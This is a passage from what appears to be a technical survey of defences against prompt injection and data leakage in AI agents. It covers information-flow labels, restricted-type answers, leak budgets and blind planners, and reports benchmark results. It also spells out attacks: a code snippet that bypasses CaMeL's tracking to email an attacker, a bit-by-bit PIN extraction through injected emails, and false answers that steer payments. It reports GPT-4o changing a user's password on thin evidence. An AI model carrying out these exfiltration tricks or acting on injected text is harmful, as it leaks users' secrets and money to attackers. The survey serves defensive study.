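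An agent can act on the visible parts of the data alone, sometimes for poor reasons. One AgentDojo task asks a banking agent to change the user's password if a recent transaction looks suspicious. FIDES showed GPT-4o the trusted amounts and dates but hid the untrusted description of a transaction. GPT-4o classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. The policy allowed the change because the context was still trusted, and the labels tracked where the evidence came from but not whether it was good enough.

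If the planner needs hidden text, it can open the variable, which is called inspection. The text then enters the context along with its label. With two levels of trust, a single inspection of untrusted text makes the context untrusted. FIDES's test then no longer calls for hiding later untrusted results, and the agent can't take actions that require a trusted context. To take them, it needs endorsement, which means relabelling untrusted data as trusted, or another exception, such as a person's approval.

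Hiding data from the planner is not enough to secure FIDES, because the planner can always inspect it. Costa and colleagues counted 21 real injections against FIDES and 152 against an ordinary planner with the policies off, and none against either with the policies on.

### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

Costa and colleagues prove that their loop can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Take two possible states of the agent's data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that differ only in private information, and write $d_1 =_L d_2$ to mean that their public parts are the same. Run the agent on $d_1$, and let $g$ be the effect on the data of exactly the steps it took. Explicit secrecy requires that

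$$d_1 =_L d_2 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

Explicit secrecy requires that the same steps leave the same public data, whatever the private data is. If the public data changes with the private data, the steps must have carried private information into a public place.

But the definition holds the steps fixed. On $d_2$ the agent might have taken different steps, so an observer who sees which steps it took can learn something about the data. Suppose an agent reads its user's medical notes and then looks up the opening hours of either a pharmacy or a gym, using a separate tool for each. Neither call has any arguments, so the confidentiality policy allows both. Yet if the agent contacts the pharmacy only when the notes mention a prescription, the pharmacy learns something about the notes. Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the timing of the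 calls or the size of the messages.

Non-interference, the stricter standard that Dongol's scheduling assistant failed, covers everything an outsider can observe, including the choice of steps. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive for agents. To enforce it, a system would essentially have to forbid every call with publicly visible effects after any call that might have read private data. An assistant that opened a private invoice could not then pay it, since the payee would see the money arrive. For similar reasons, web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, enforce only explicit secrecy.

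In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object that relaxed guarantees are hard to audit. When FIDES lets a value through under a deliberate exception, a reviewer of that run cannot tell whether the exception worked as intended or hid a leak.

They also show how easily a tracker can miss the influence of a choice. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to catch such influence, but Garby and colleagues get around it with an old trick that uses a branch the program does not take. A version of their example tells an attacker whether a bank balance is above some threshold:

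```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

If the balance is high, the program sets `tmp` to false and labels it private. It then skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label. The last test therefore appears to depend only on public data, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The attacker learns whether the balance is high from whether the email is sent, even though `rich`, which controls the email, is never labeled private.

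Garby and colleagues found another leak outside CaMeL's interpreter, in the ordinary Python loop that retries failed plans. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on private data, and nothing tracks that dependence. Each attempt reveals one bit, so an attacker who can cause enough retries can extract the whole secret.

*SPA* deals with choices by keeping a label for the control context, the circumstances in which a step runs. It checks each step $s$ of a plan under the label

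$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}(s) = pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \lambda(x_n)$$

where $pc$ is the label of the control context and $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the variables that the step uses. This records influence that explicit secrecy leaves out. But an extra term in a join can only make the result more restrictive, so *SPA*'s approach may add to over-tainting.

Garby and colleagues prove non-interference for every program in their language for agents, and a computer checked the proof. As is common in such proofs, an observer may still learn something from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

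This is consistent with the objection of Costa and colleagues, which is to non-interference without exceptions. Garby and colleagues agree that real policies need an override, and their language has an explicit command for endorsing untrusted data. A reviewer can therefore find every exception by searching the program for that command, which is an advantage over FIDES. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsement leaves the protection of private data intact.

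### Estimating which inputs mattered

Over-tainting would be less of a problem if a system could find out which inputs the model actually used. Siddiqui and colleagues do this by testing whether the model still needs the restricted ones. In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City, and a search returns two results. A trusted source gives about 8.4 million and an untrusted one gives about 8 million. Their method works as follows:

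1. The model answers from both results, and the answer $y$ starts with an untrusted label.
2. The program removes the untrusted result and measures how likely the model now finds the same answer $y$.
3. If the likelihood has fallen only a little, the model writes a new answer from the trusted result alone.
4. The program discards the old answer and returns the new one with a trusted label.

For the test in step 2, let $x$ be the user's question, $C$ the full set of documents, and $C_{|L'}$ the documents whose labels are no more restrictive than $L'$. Let $U$ score how well a set of documents predicts the answer. The program may use the label $L'$ if

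$$U(y \mid x, C) - U(y \mid x, C_{|L'}) \leq \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the loss that the designer will tolerate.

The estimate of influence can be wrong, and an attacker can try to manipulate it, but the program never returns the old answer under the new label. If the program wrongly drops a document that mattered, the new answer still contains nothing from that document. It may be a worse answer, though, so the user can't be certain of its quality. A stranger's document can also affect whether the program uses the reduced set. Explicit secrecy does not cover this kind of influence through choice.

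Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on 40 short agent conversations, 20 of which allowed a more permissive label. With Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the method found that label in 17 of the 20 cases using the smaller version and in 19 using the larger one. Asking the model which documents it had used produced the label in 9 and 16 cases, respectively. The results are encouraging, but 20 hand-written cases are few, and the method did worse on longer texts. On questions about pairs of news articles, the method with the smaller model found a more permissive label in 57% of the 647 cases where one existed.

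The number of extra model calls is small when there are only two labels, but it can grow exponentially with the number of documents when each document has its own label. An attacker can also add distracting text that keeps the label restrictive, which leaks nothing but stops the agent from using the answer.

RTBAS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, removes data before the planner chooses its next action. A screener first picks out the parts of the conversation that seem relevant to that action. RTBAS joins their labels into one and redacts everything with a more restrictive label. The planner then chooses a tool based on what remains, and RTBAS asks the user for confirmation if the policy forbids the call.

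Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the conversation and lists the relevant parts. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input bears on the output. The policy holds even when a screener is wrong. If an injection causes the screener to mark it as relevant, its untrusted label joins the context and the policy applies. If the screener wrongly leaves something out, the planner doesn't see it and may fail the task.

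RTBAS's policy checks remain certain, but the agent is less certain to finish its task. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Without attacks, it completed 10% fewer tasks than an undefended agent with the language-model screener and 7.4% fewer with the attention screener. On the Slack tasks, completion fell to 22% and 33%, respectively. Many of those tasks require the agent to act on untrusted web pages, so even a perfect screener would have to keep the untrusted label. The tests skipped forbidden calls instead of asking a user to approve them, so the agent would complete more tasks if a user approved the legitimate calls.

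For a separate test of privacy, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 cases about payments, flights and shopping. A system that asks the user before every call asked needlessly in 11 cases. RTBAS did so in three cases with the language-model screener and in six with the attention screener. With either screener, it also failed to ask in four cases where it should have. RTBAS is designed so that such a mistake withholds the private data from the planner instead of leaking it.

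A system that used attention scores to drop labels without also removing the data would lose this protection. *Sightline* (2026) has a computer-checked proof that, to a first approximation, an input reaches a model's output only through the attention that reads it. When *Sightline* estimates data flow in an agent, it removes about half of the labels from inputs that did not affect the output. But the proof also shows that faint attention does not prove an input had no effect, so dropping a label on that evidence alone always carries some risk.

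*GIF* (2026) measures how much a passage influences a model's output, rather than only whether it does. It makes small changes to the passage's internal representation and calculates how much information about those changes appears in the output. Someone then has to decide how much influence is acceptable for each action, since a small influence may be harmless in a summary but enough to change which account receives a payment.

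Another approach keeps the cautious labels and has a model judge the doubtful cases. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model receives an output and the protected records that may have affected it, and answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because giving reasons could reveal the records. Unlike a search for matching words, this check can catch a paraphrase. But the model can also misjudge a paraphrase, so the final decision no longer has the certainty of a rule.

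NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, gives up prevention altogether. It examines the log after the agent has finished, so it can help an investigator find the email that led to a payment but cannot stop the payment. It looks for three kinds of influence:

- text from a source that reappears in a later action, perhaps reworded;
- text that changes which action the agent takes without appearing in it;
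- text that the agent stores in memory and uses in a later session.

To detect reused text, NeuroTaint looks for planted marker codes, shared wording and similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it uses a language model to estimate whether the agent would have acted the same way if a neutral placeholder had replaced the source. The model also gives a confidence level. The verdicts therefore depend on similarity thresholds and a language model's estimate.

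Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, text from an untrusted or sensitive source should influence a later action. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES:

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---:|---:|
| Influences found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Influences missed | 13 | 92 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| F1 score | 0.928 | 0.522 |

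The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of influences found. By these figures, FIDES did little better than a coin toss. But Costa and colleagues designed it to block actions in advance, while Cai and colleagues used it as a detector that treats a path from a source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence. A system that must stop every possible flow will also flag paths that carry nothing. The false alarms show how large a drawback over-tainting is, and FIDES has to accept them to keep its guarantee.

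The misses are harder to explain. Forty of the 92 misses come from four frameworks in which the FIDES detector raised no alarms, which suggests a problem with how it was connected to them. Cai and colleagues also list FIDES as missing a case in which a poisoned search result makes the agent send data to an attacker. In the loop Costa and colleagues describe, reading that result would make the planner's context untrusted, and the policy on consequential actions would block the call.

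Memory is a more convincing weakness. In one scenario, an agent stores a confidential sales forecast and puts it in a report three days later. If the program discards its labels when the first session ends, it has no record in the second that the forecast was confidential. NeuroTaint saves the labels with the stored text, but in ten of its 13 misses, repeated rewording or storage had made the text less similar to its source.

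NeuroTaint and FIDES performed almost equally on two older benchmarks that score unsafe actions instead of influence. On the basic version of InjecAgent, their F1 scores were 0.994 and 0.993, respectively. On a selection from ToolEmu, both scored 0.760.

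## Yes-or-no answers and other small disclosures to the planner

In the calendar task, the planner needs only a yes or no about the hidden emails, and opening them would reveal far more. Several systems therefore let the planner query the quarantined model and read the answer, as long as the answer is too narrow to hold an instruction, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. This widens the planner's access as little as possible and builds on the exception for fixed categories in the original Dual LLM pattern.

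### The calendar request in five steps

Costa and colleagues show how FIDES could complete the calendar task. With simplified variable names, the calls are:

```
1. read_emails(number=3)                                  -> #emails
2. query_llm("Does any email ask for a meeting?",
             #emails, output=bool)                        -> #answer
3. inspect(#answer)                                       -> true
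4. query_llm("Extract the event details",
             #emails, output=event_details)               -> #event
5. set_event(#event)
```

The variable-passing planner got stuck after the second call. Here that call also declares the answer's type as `bool`, short for Boolean, which allows only the values true and false. The software that runs the quarantined model blocks any other output, so even an email that has taken over the model completely can only make it answer "true" or "false". In step 3, the planner reads the answer and stops if it is false. The planner never sees the day, time or guests.

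The answer can also be a choice from a list. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the choice be between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email. The planner reads the choice and then makes the calls for that task.

Strictly speaking, step 3 breaks their informal rule that the model should choose each tool call based only on trusted inputs, since the answer comes from strangers' emails. They propose a looser rule for such cases because a Boolean alone is unlikely to lead to a prompt injection. That seems right, since a Boolean can't contain an instruction. But they left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo experiments because they found them unnecessary for most of the tasks, so their results don't show how well the method works.

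### What each type of answer can carry

FIDES makes the type part of the label. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can hold:

$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum}[\text{"a"}, \text{"b"}, \text{"c"}] \sqsubseteq \text{string}$$

An `enum` is a choice from a fixed list, and a `string` is free text, which can hold any amount of information. A policy can then treat an untrusted yes or no differently from untrusted text. It might let the agent create an event based on a yes or no but not on text, which amounts to endorsing the yes or no. It can also make exceptions for private data, called declassification, by letting an answer go to people who aren't allowed to read the document it came from.

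An answer with $n$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among three tasks carries at most about 1.6. But a fixed list of answers can be any length, and in FIDES the planner writes the list. A single answer chosen from a list of 10,000 entries could reveal a four-digit PIN.

Garby and colleagues close this gap by writing the list into the program in advance. Their function relabels an answer as trusted, checks whether it is on the list, and returns the trusted copy only if it is. Otherwise it returns the original, still marked as untrusted, which later checks will refuse. They have not yet proved a formal limit on the information that gets through. The function would also help their own banking agent little, because no short list contains the account numbers and payment amounts the agent needs from untrusted files.

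*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows numbers as well as Booleans and fixed lists, because a number can't express a command. A single whole number can still hold a PIN or a much longer secret, so it isn't a small disclosure in the sense that FIDES uses. The paper limits the length of lists of numbers, since a long enough list could spell out a message for the planner to decode. These restrictions therefore protect integrity but do little for confidentiality.

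They tried it on three agents that cannot work without some information from untrusted text:

- The shopping agent's quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
- The calendar agent's quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of predefined time slots.
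- The bug-fixing agent's quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a category of bug, the numbers of the suspicious files and lines, and the likely role of each passage of code.

| Agent | Tasks completed, full text | Tasks completed, restricted types | Successful attacks, full text | Successful attacks, restricted types |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
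| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing, probably because their tasks need little more from the text than a score or a time slot. A bug report is harder to reduce to categories and line numbers, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of an explanation in ordinary language. They also needed considerable trial and error to find a workable set of fields for it. The zeros mainly confirm that the software worked as intended, since each agent faced only one fixed injection text and the design rules out such attacks anyway.

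*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) applies the same idea to web pages by hiding the parts that strangers can write. The agent asks about a hidden part by giving its identifier, a question and a type for the answer, which can be a Boolean, a number, a date or a choice from a list. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with its own design on GitLab, a site for sharing code. The masking method completed 75.3% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded.

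As a precaution, *Secure-CUA* (2026) sends each question to a fresh call of the quarantined model, with a screenshot that has everything but the relevant passage blacked out. A hostile comment therefore cannot affect the answer to a question about a different comment. The design still discloses the approximate length of a hidden passage, even if no one asks for it.

### Fourteen answers and a PIN

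Small answers add up. The arithmetic and the two examples here are this reference's own. Suppose that a hidden note contains a four-digit PIN, and the planner asks whether the PIN is 5000 or higher. Whatever the answer, half of the 10,000 possibilities remain, and the next question can halve them again. Thirteen answers can distinguish only $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ possibilities, but fourteen can distinguish $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, which is enough for any PIN. In general, $k$ answers with $n_1, \ldots, n_k$ possible values carry at most

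$$\log_2 n_1 + \log_2 n_2 + \cdots + \log_2 n_k$$

bits, so $n$ yes-or-no answers carry up to $n$ bits.

A policy that allows each yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit doesn't limit how much the answers disclose in total. FIDES's type labels don't limit it either, because they don't track the number of answers. The join of `bool` and `bool` is `bool`, so fourteen answers together get the same type as one.

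A well-behaved planner has no reason to ask about the PIN, and an attacker who controls only the hidden text can't make it ask, but the attacker may be able to get the PIN without that question. For example, an agent might reply to every email requesting a meeting. The attacker sends it fourteen emails, one for each binary digit of the PIN, and for each email the planner asks the quarantined model, "Does this email ask for a meeting?" If the quarantined model can see the whole mailbox, including the note with the PIN, each email can instruct it to answer yes if the corresponding digit is 1 and no if it is 0. The attacker then reads the PIN from which emails get a reply, even though every question was harmless and every answer had the permitted form. *Secure-CUA*'s precaution would stop this particular attack, because the model would never see the note and the attacker's email together.

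A more general remedy is to keep a running total and stop disclosing when it reaches a limit. Measuring leaks in this way belongs to a branch of computer security called quantitative information flow. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, built a budget of this kind for a related problem. In their system, ADLER, a small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a large model in the cloud sees only what the user has approved, such as the question. The two write the answer together:

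1. The cloud model proposes the next words of the answer, with a probability for each candidate.
2. The device shifts the probabilities towards words that the document supports, and picks a word.
3. A ledger on the device charges the answer's budget according to the size of the shift.
4. When the budget runs out, the device stops shifting and picks words as if it had never read the document.

The cloud model receives only the answer so far, so it learns about the document from nothing else that the device writes.

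Yuan and colleagues measure the budget in nats (about 1.44 bits each). A random six-digit code holds about 13.8 nats. They prove that a budget of 4 nats limits the cloud's chance of guessing the code to at most 34%. Limiting the chance to one in a thousand would require a budget of 0.006 nats, which leaves almost no room to use the document. Budgets add up across answers, so ten answers about the same document with 4 nats each can disclose up to 40 nats. Yuan and colleagues therefore say that the ledger should cover the document as a whole. An agent's designer could do the same with restricted answers by recording $\log_2 n$ bits for each answer against every document that the quarantined model read.

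The effect of a tight budget depends on the task. On mathematics problems whose numbers the cloud model could not see, ADLER with the smaller of two device models solved about 75% with no limit, 49% with a budget of 64 nats, and 1% with a budget of 16, which was no better than the cloud model alone. Answers to questions about documents were shorter. Half of them used 10 nats or less even without a limit, and a budget of 16 changed the scores little. But 16 nats is more than the information in the whole six-digit code, so such a budget does not guarantee that a short secret stays private. In tests with planted codes, none of the 48 answers to questions asking for the code contained it at that budget, but the proof does not guarantee this result.

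### A permitted answer can be false

Limiting what an answer can contain doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. In Willison's account of CaMeL, the planner's program queries the quarantined model for Bob's address and requires the result to be an email address. This rules out a paragraph of instructions but still allows the attacker's email address.

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their types do not stop an attacker from misleading the planner with false information. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a hijacked model "can still select an allowed false value", and treats the choice to trust that value as a separate decision. Chow and colleagues call this kind of attack outcome manipulation and do not aim to prevent it. In their example, an agent buys a product as the user asked, but a seller's text tricks it into buying a counterfeit.

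The number of bits in an answer is a poor guide to the harm it can do. In the calendar example, a false "true" gets the attacker an entry in the user's calendar, which they could have got by asking for a meeting. Now suppose the user wants the agent to pay an invoice only if it matches the order on file. An invoice with an inflated amount would normally fail that check, but an injection in it could make the quarantined model answer "true", and that single bit would make the agent pay. A designer could have ordinary code compare the two amounts, but many questions about text can't be answered that way.

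Garby and colleagues observed a false value getting through in practice. The only two successful attacks on their banking agent involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed those contents, and the money went to the attacker. Without endorsement, the agent would have refused the attacker's payment, but also the one the user wanted. Garby and colleagues think no defence based on information flow could solve this, since telling the two requests apart requires judging what the file means.

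Jacob and colleagues' median offers some protection when many people have reviewed the same thing. One hijacked review can produce one false score, which usually moves the median very little. An attacker who can post most of the reviews can still control the median.

### Error messages and failed calls

A planner can also learn about hidden data without asking anything. When a call fails, the program usually returns an error message so that the planner can try something else, and that message may contain hidden text. For example, a failed contact search might return "No contact named" followed by whatever name the quarantined model took from a stranger's email, which would expose the planner to text the stranger wrote.

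Chow and colleagues had to deal with this in Baya, a web agent whose planner writes a program before the agent visits the site. Websites often have rules that their documentation leaves out. One shop's documentation lists the quantity as optional when adding a product to a wish list, but the request fails without it. When a program fails, the planner gets it back with an error message and may rewrite it, up to three times. The message may identify a missing field or a filter the site doesn't support, but it must not contain a review, a username or anything else from the site's content. The program may also return the number of results it found, but not the results.

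This protection depends on the code that produces the messages never repeating text an attacker could have written. Chow and colleagues assume that it doesn't, and they exclude any interface that does from their threat model. The assumption is reasonable for their four test sites, whose interfaces they prepared by hand, but it would be much harder to check for the wider web.

An error message discloses that a call failed even if it contains no hidden text. FIDES notifies the planner when a policy blocks a call, which helps the planner recover. But whether the policy blocks an email can depend on who may read the hidden text. If the policy blocks sending a variable to one colleague but allows sending it to another, the planner learns something about who may read that text. CaMeL's retry loop has a similar weakness, because an attacker can use it to extract a secret one bit at a time. CaMeL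 censors its error messages before the planner sees them, but Garby and colleagues point out that this censoring has no formal guarantee.

Rejected drafts can disclose data too. Yuan and colleagues examined a common way of speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts the next few words and a large one accepts or rejects them. In their test, the large model ran in the cloud, and only the small one had read a document containing a secret code. In 5 of the 48 sessions that asked for the code, the small model sent the whole code to the cloud in drafts that the large model rejected. The code never appeared in an answer, so someone checking only the answers would have missed the leak.

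Garby and colleagues avoid the problem by having their planner test its program on invented data. The planner first writes and repairs the program in a practice bank, where files contain placeholder text and payments move no money, so the error messages contain no private data. It then writes a final version, which runs on the real account. If that version fails, the planner gets no error message and no second attempt, and they call the lack of error recovery a considerable weakness of their agent. An undocumented rule like the shop's required quantity would cause such a failure, unless whoever built the practice environment already knew about it.

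## Planning for every case in advance

A planner that gets no error messages can recover from a failed step only if its program already contains the recovery. In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues tested how far a planner can get this way by applying CaMeL to computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen as a person does. This kind of task seems to require constant observation, but the planner never sees the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever windows, menus and pop-ups might appear.

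### Observe, verify, act

An ordinary computer-use agent takes a screenshot, chooses what to click or type, and repeats this until it has finished. Any screenshot may contain text from a stranger, such as an advertisement or a forum post. CaMeL's planner receives no screenshots, so it writes its plan without information about what is on the screen, including whether a browser is open.

Foerster and colleagues call their system CaMeL-NOVA, for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action". The planner, usually OpenAI's GPT-5, writes one program for the whole task. While the program runs, a perception model, which is a quarantined model that can read images, answers questions about the screen. CaMeL's interpreter uses the answers to pick a branch. The planner's instructions tell it to build the program from three steps:

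1. Observe: the program requests a short description of the screen or a list of its elements.
2. Verify: the program submits the description together with a hypothesis, such as "We are viewing a website", and a quarantined model answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. Act: depending on the answer, the program requests the position of a button or text field, clicks or types there, and checks whether the screen changed.

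One of the test tasks is "Browse the natural products database." Much simplified, GPT-5's plan for it looks like this:

```
screen = describe("Is a website, a new tab or the desktop showing?")
if verify(screen, "A website is open") == OK:
    box = find("the site's own search box")
    if box was found:
        click(box)
        type("natural products database")
    if verify(page_text(), "The page is about natural products") != OK:
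        search the web from the address bar
elif verify(screen, "The desktop is showing") == OK:
    open the browser and search the web
else:
    search the web from the address bar
```

The full plan is far longer. It checks for a cookie notice at three points, and each time it lists four descriptions of the button in case the perception model doesn't recognise the first.

The task starts on drugs.com, and the database is a section of that site, several menus down. The planner has no access to this information. Its plans often left the open site to search for databases that it had learned about in training, so Foerster and colleagues added advice to explore an open website first. They also wrote advice on cookie notices, menus and scrolling, and they chose the three steps by studying which plans had succeeded on the benchmark. Some of what the plans anticipated therefore came from people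 who had seen the screens. This does not weaken the isolation, since the developers are trusted, but the advice may help less with software they did not study.

As with any CaMeL plan, a false report can still steer the program into the wrong branch.

### OSWorld and the size of the plans

The test was *OSWorld* (2024), a set of 369 tasks on a real computer, with scripts that check the results. The tasks cover web browsing, office documents, email, image editing, programming and work across several applications. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor, reports that the median original task takes a person about two minutes.

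Even so, the plans were much larger than those CaMeL needs for AgentDojo, where the planner calls named tools and can list most of the possible outcomes:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | OSWorld, basic instructions | OSWorld, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

CaMeL-NOVA's plans have almost one branch for every tool call. About 24 of the 40 branches depend on the perception model's output. The planner receives no information about the screen, but the screen's contents determine which path the program follows at most branches.

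A program with forty branches can handle many more than forty sequences of screens, because it doesn't always need a separate path for each one. If each of five steps could bring up any of three screens, there are $3^5 = 243$ possible sequences. But if the program deals with each screen and then returns to the same point, as when it dismisses a cookie notice and carries on, it needs only three branches per step, or 15 in all. When an early screen changes everything that has to follow, the program does need separate paths.

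The extra branches helped a great deal. Foerster and colleagues compared CaMeL-NOVA with a version that had only basic instructions and no function for verifying hypotheses. On 60 tasks, with three attempts at each, the basic version solved 11 (18.3%) and CaMeL-NOVA solved 35 (58.3%). On the first attempt alone, they solved 4 and 25. The basic version completed short tasks, such as changing a font size, but failed when a task had several parts. Because the instructions and the verification function changed together, the experiment does not separate their effects.

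Those 60 tasks were the ones that UI-TARS, a small open model from ByteDance for operating screens, had already solved on its own. The result is good evidence that the planning method matters, but because the tasks were not a random sample, 58.3% is not an estimate of how often CaMeL-NOVA completes OSWorld tasks.

### What the 57% and the 19% measure

In their abstract, Foerster and colleagues write that the design retains up to 57% of frontier models' performance and improves smaller open models' performance by up to 19%. Neither figure is a completion rate, and both depend on repeated attempts.

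The 57% is a share of the 109 tasks that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, each in one attempt of at most 15 steps. With Claude as the perception model, CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt.

This comparison understates the protected version's performance in some ways and overstates it in others. Foerster and colleagues did not run the protected version with Claude on the 230 other tasks that scripts could score, all of which Claude alone had failed, so they missed any it might have solved. Some of Claude's 109 successes were also probably lucky, and Claude might not have repeated them all. On the other hand, the limit of 15 steps held Claude back. It completed 37.7% of OSWorld in this test, against a published 58.1% with 50 steps. With more steps, the unprotected agent would have solved more tasks, probably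 longer ones that are harder to plan in advance.

The best-of-five figure is also less meaningful for everyday use than for benchmarking. OSWorld's scripts can identify the attempt that worked, but a user's computer has no such script, and a failed attempt may already have changed a file or sent a message. Foerster and colleagues present the figure as what an agent could achieve if it could pick the best of five plans. They point out that no plan depends on an earlier failure, so a planner can write all five at once.

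The 19% comes from UI-TARS on the whole benchmark, where the two sides had different numbers of attempts. The last column below includes 30 tasks that no script can score. OSWorld counts these tasks as successes for every agent.

| Agent | Attempts | Solved, of 339 scored tasks | Solved, of all 369 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| UI-TARS alone | one | 60 (17.7%) | 90 (24.4%) |
| CaMeL-NOVA with UI-TARS | one | 51 (15.0%) | 81 (22.0%) |
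| CaMeL-NOVA with UI-TARS | best of three | 77 (22.7%) | 107 (29.0%) |

The 19% improvement is relative, a rise from 24.4% to 29.0%. With one attempt each, CaMeL-NOVA solved 15% fewer of the scored tasks than UI-TARS alone, which is still impressive for a planner with no view of the screen.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison. Its system, COBRA, also has a blind planner and adds limits on what the agent may do in each branch. The researchers tested agents with and without this protection on 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld that includes named software tools, allowing both up to five attempts.

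| Model that operates the screen | Completed alone | COBRA's planner | Completed with COBRA |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | Kimi K2.5 | 25.5% |
| UI-TARS | 23.5% | GPT-5 | 36.8% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 23.8% | GPT-5 | 32.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 30.7% | GPT-5 | 33.2% |

When the same model planned and operated the screen, the protected agent completed about three quarters as many tasks as the unprotected one with Sonnet 5, and three fifths as many with Kimi. Small models did better under COBRA, but it also gave them GPT-5 as a planner. With OpenCUA, the gain fell from 8.6 points to 2.5 when a larger version operated the screen. The small models' improvement is therefore better evidence that a strong planner helps a weak agent than that isolation doesn't reduce performance.

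The effect also varied by application. Sonnet 5 completed 14 of 47 spreadsheet tasks, down from 35, but 18 of 23 tasks in the programming editor VS Code, up from 14. This may be because the right spreadsheet operation often depends on what is in the cells, whereas an editor's menus and settings are much the same on every computer.

Zingrillo and colleagues also partly solved the problem of choosing among attempts. They had GPT-5 write five plans with different strategies and merge them into one program, which the agent ran once. With UI-TARS operating the screen, first-attempt successes rose from 78 to 105 of the 361 tasks, although the planner received no new information. Five separate attempts still did better, with 133 successes. Merging also raised the cost of planning from about $0.33 to $0.59 per task.

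The comparison of COBRA with CaMeL-NOVA on 86 shared tasks also involves unequal numbers of attempts. COBRA completed 36 tasks with five attempts at each. CaMeL-NOVA completed 22, which matches Foerster and colleagues' results for three attempts.

### Token costs and an exception for FIDES

On 17 tasks, Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version built on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sends the planner the whole history at every step. With up to five attempts per task, model fees for the 17 tasks were $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. The unprotected agent had no fees because it used UI-TARS, which ran locally.

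Most of CaMeL's cost came from writing the long plans. A small model on the user's own machine can read the screenshots repeatedly, and it appears to be good enough for this. Of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone, CaMeL-NOVA completed 65.0% in five attempts with UI-TARS as the perception model and 68.3% with Claude.

To get FIDES working, Foerster and colleagues had to let its planner read yes-or-no answers, such as whether a browser was open. They limited the planner to 15 mouse or keyboard actions, 70 function calls of any kind, and five uses of any one variable. They acknowledge that without limits, a planner could eventually extract everything on the screen by asking repeatedly. Even with 70 calls, it could in principle extract a short secret such as a PIN.

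This wider access brought no clear benefit. The FIDES version solved 20 of the same 60 tasks on the first attempt and 40 within five attempts, while CaMeL-NOVA solved 25 and 39. On these tasks, a planner that wrote both outcomes into its program did about as well as one that read the answer and then decided.

### Can foresight replace observation?

Foerster and colleagues argue that today's agents watch the screen at every step because designers built them that way, and that many tasks do not require it. Applications follow regular patterns, so a planner that knows them can often work out in advance what might appear. Tasks that seem to depend on the data may then need little of it. They suggest reducing this dependence further by training the planner on the kinds of tasks it will face, having it include more checks of the screen, and explaining to it how good plans work.

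Strictly speaking, most of these tasks remain data dependent, because no single sequence of clicks works both when a browser is open and when it is closed. The experiments support the weaker claim that a planner can often list the states that matter and write a branch for each.

They also expect better reasoning models to raise completion rates without any change to the isolation. Their evidence is that changing the planner made a large difference, while changing the perception model made little. Of nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 in five attempts, Grok 4 solved 10, and the other seven solved between four and six, including the newer GPT-5.1, which solved six. But GPT-5 solved only three on its first attempt, while Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro solved five each. Its lead came from later attempts, where its plans varied enough to succeed after earlier ones had failed. With so few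 tasks, these results are weak evidence of which model foresees the most in a single plan.

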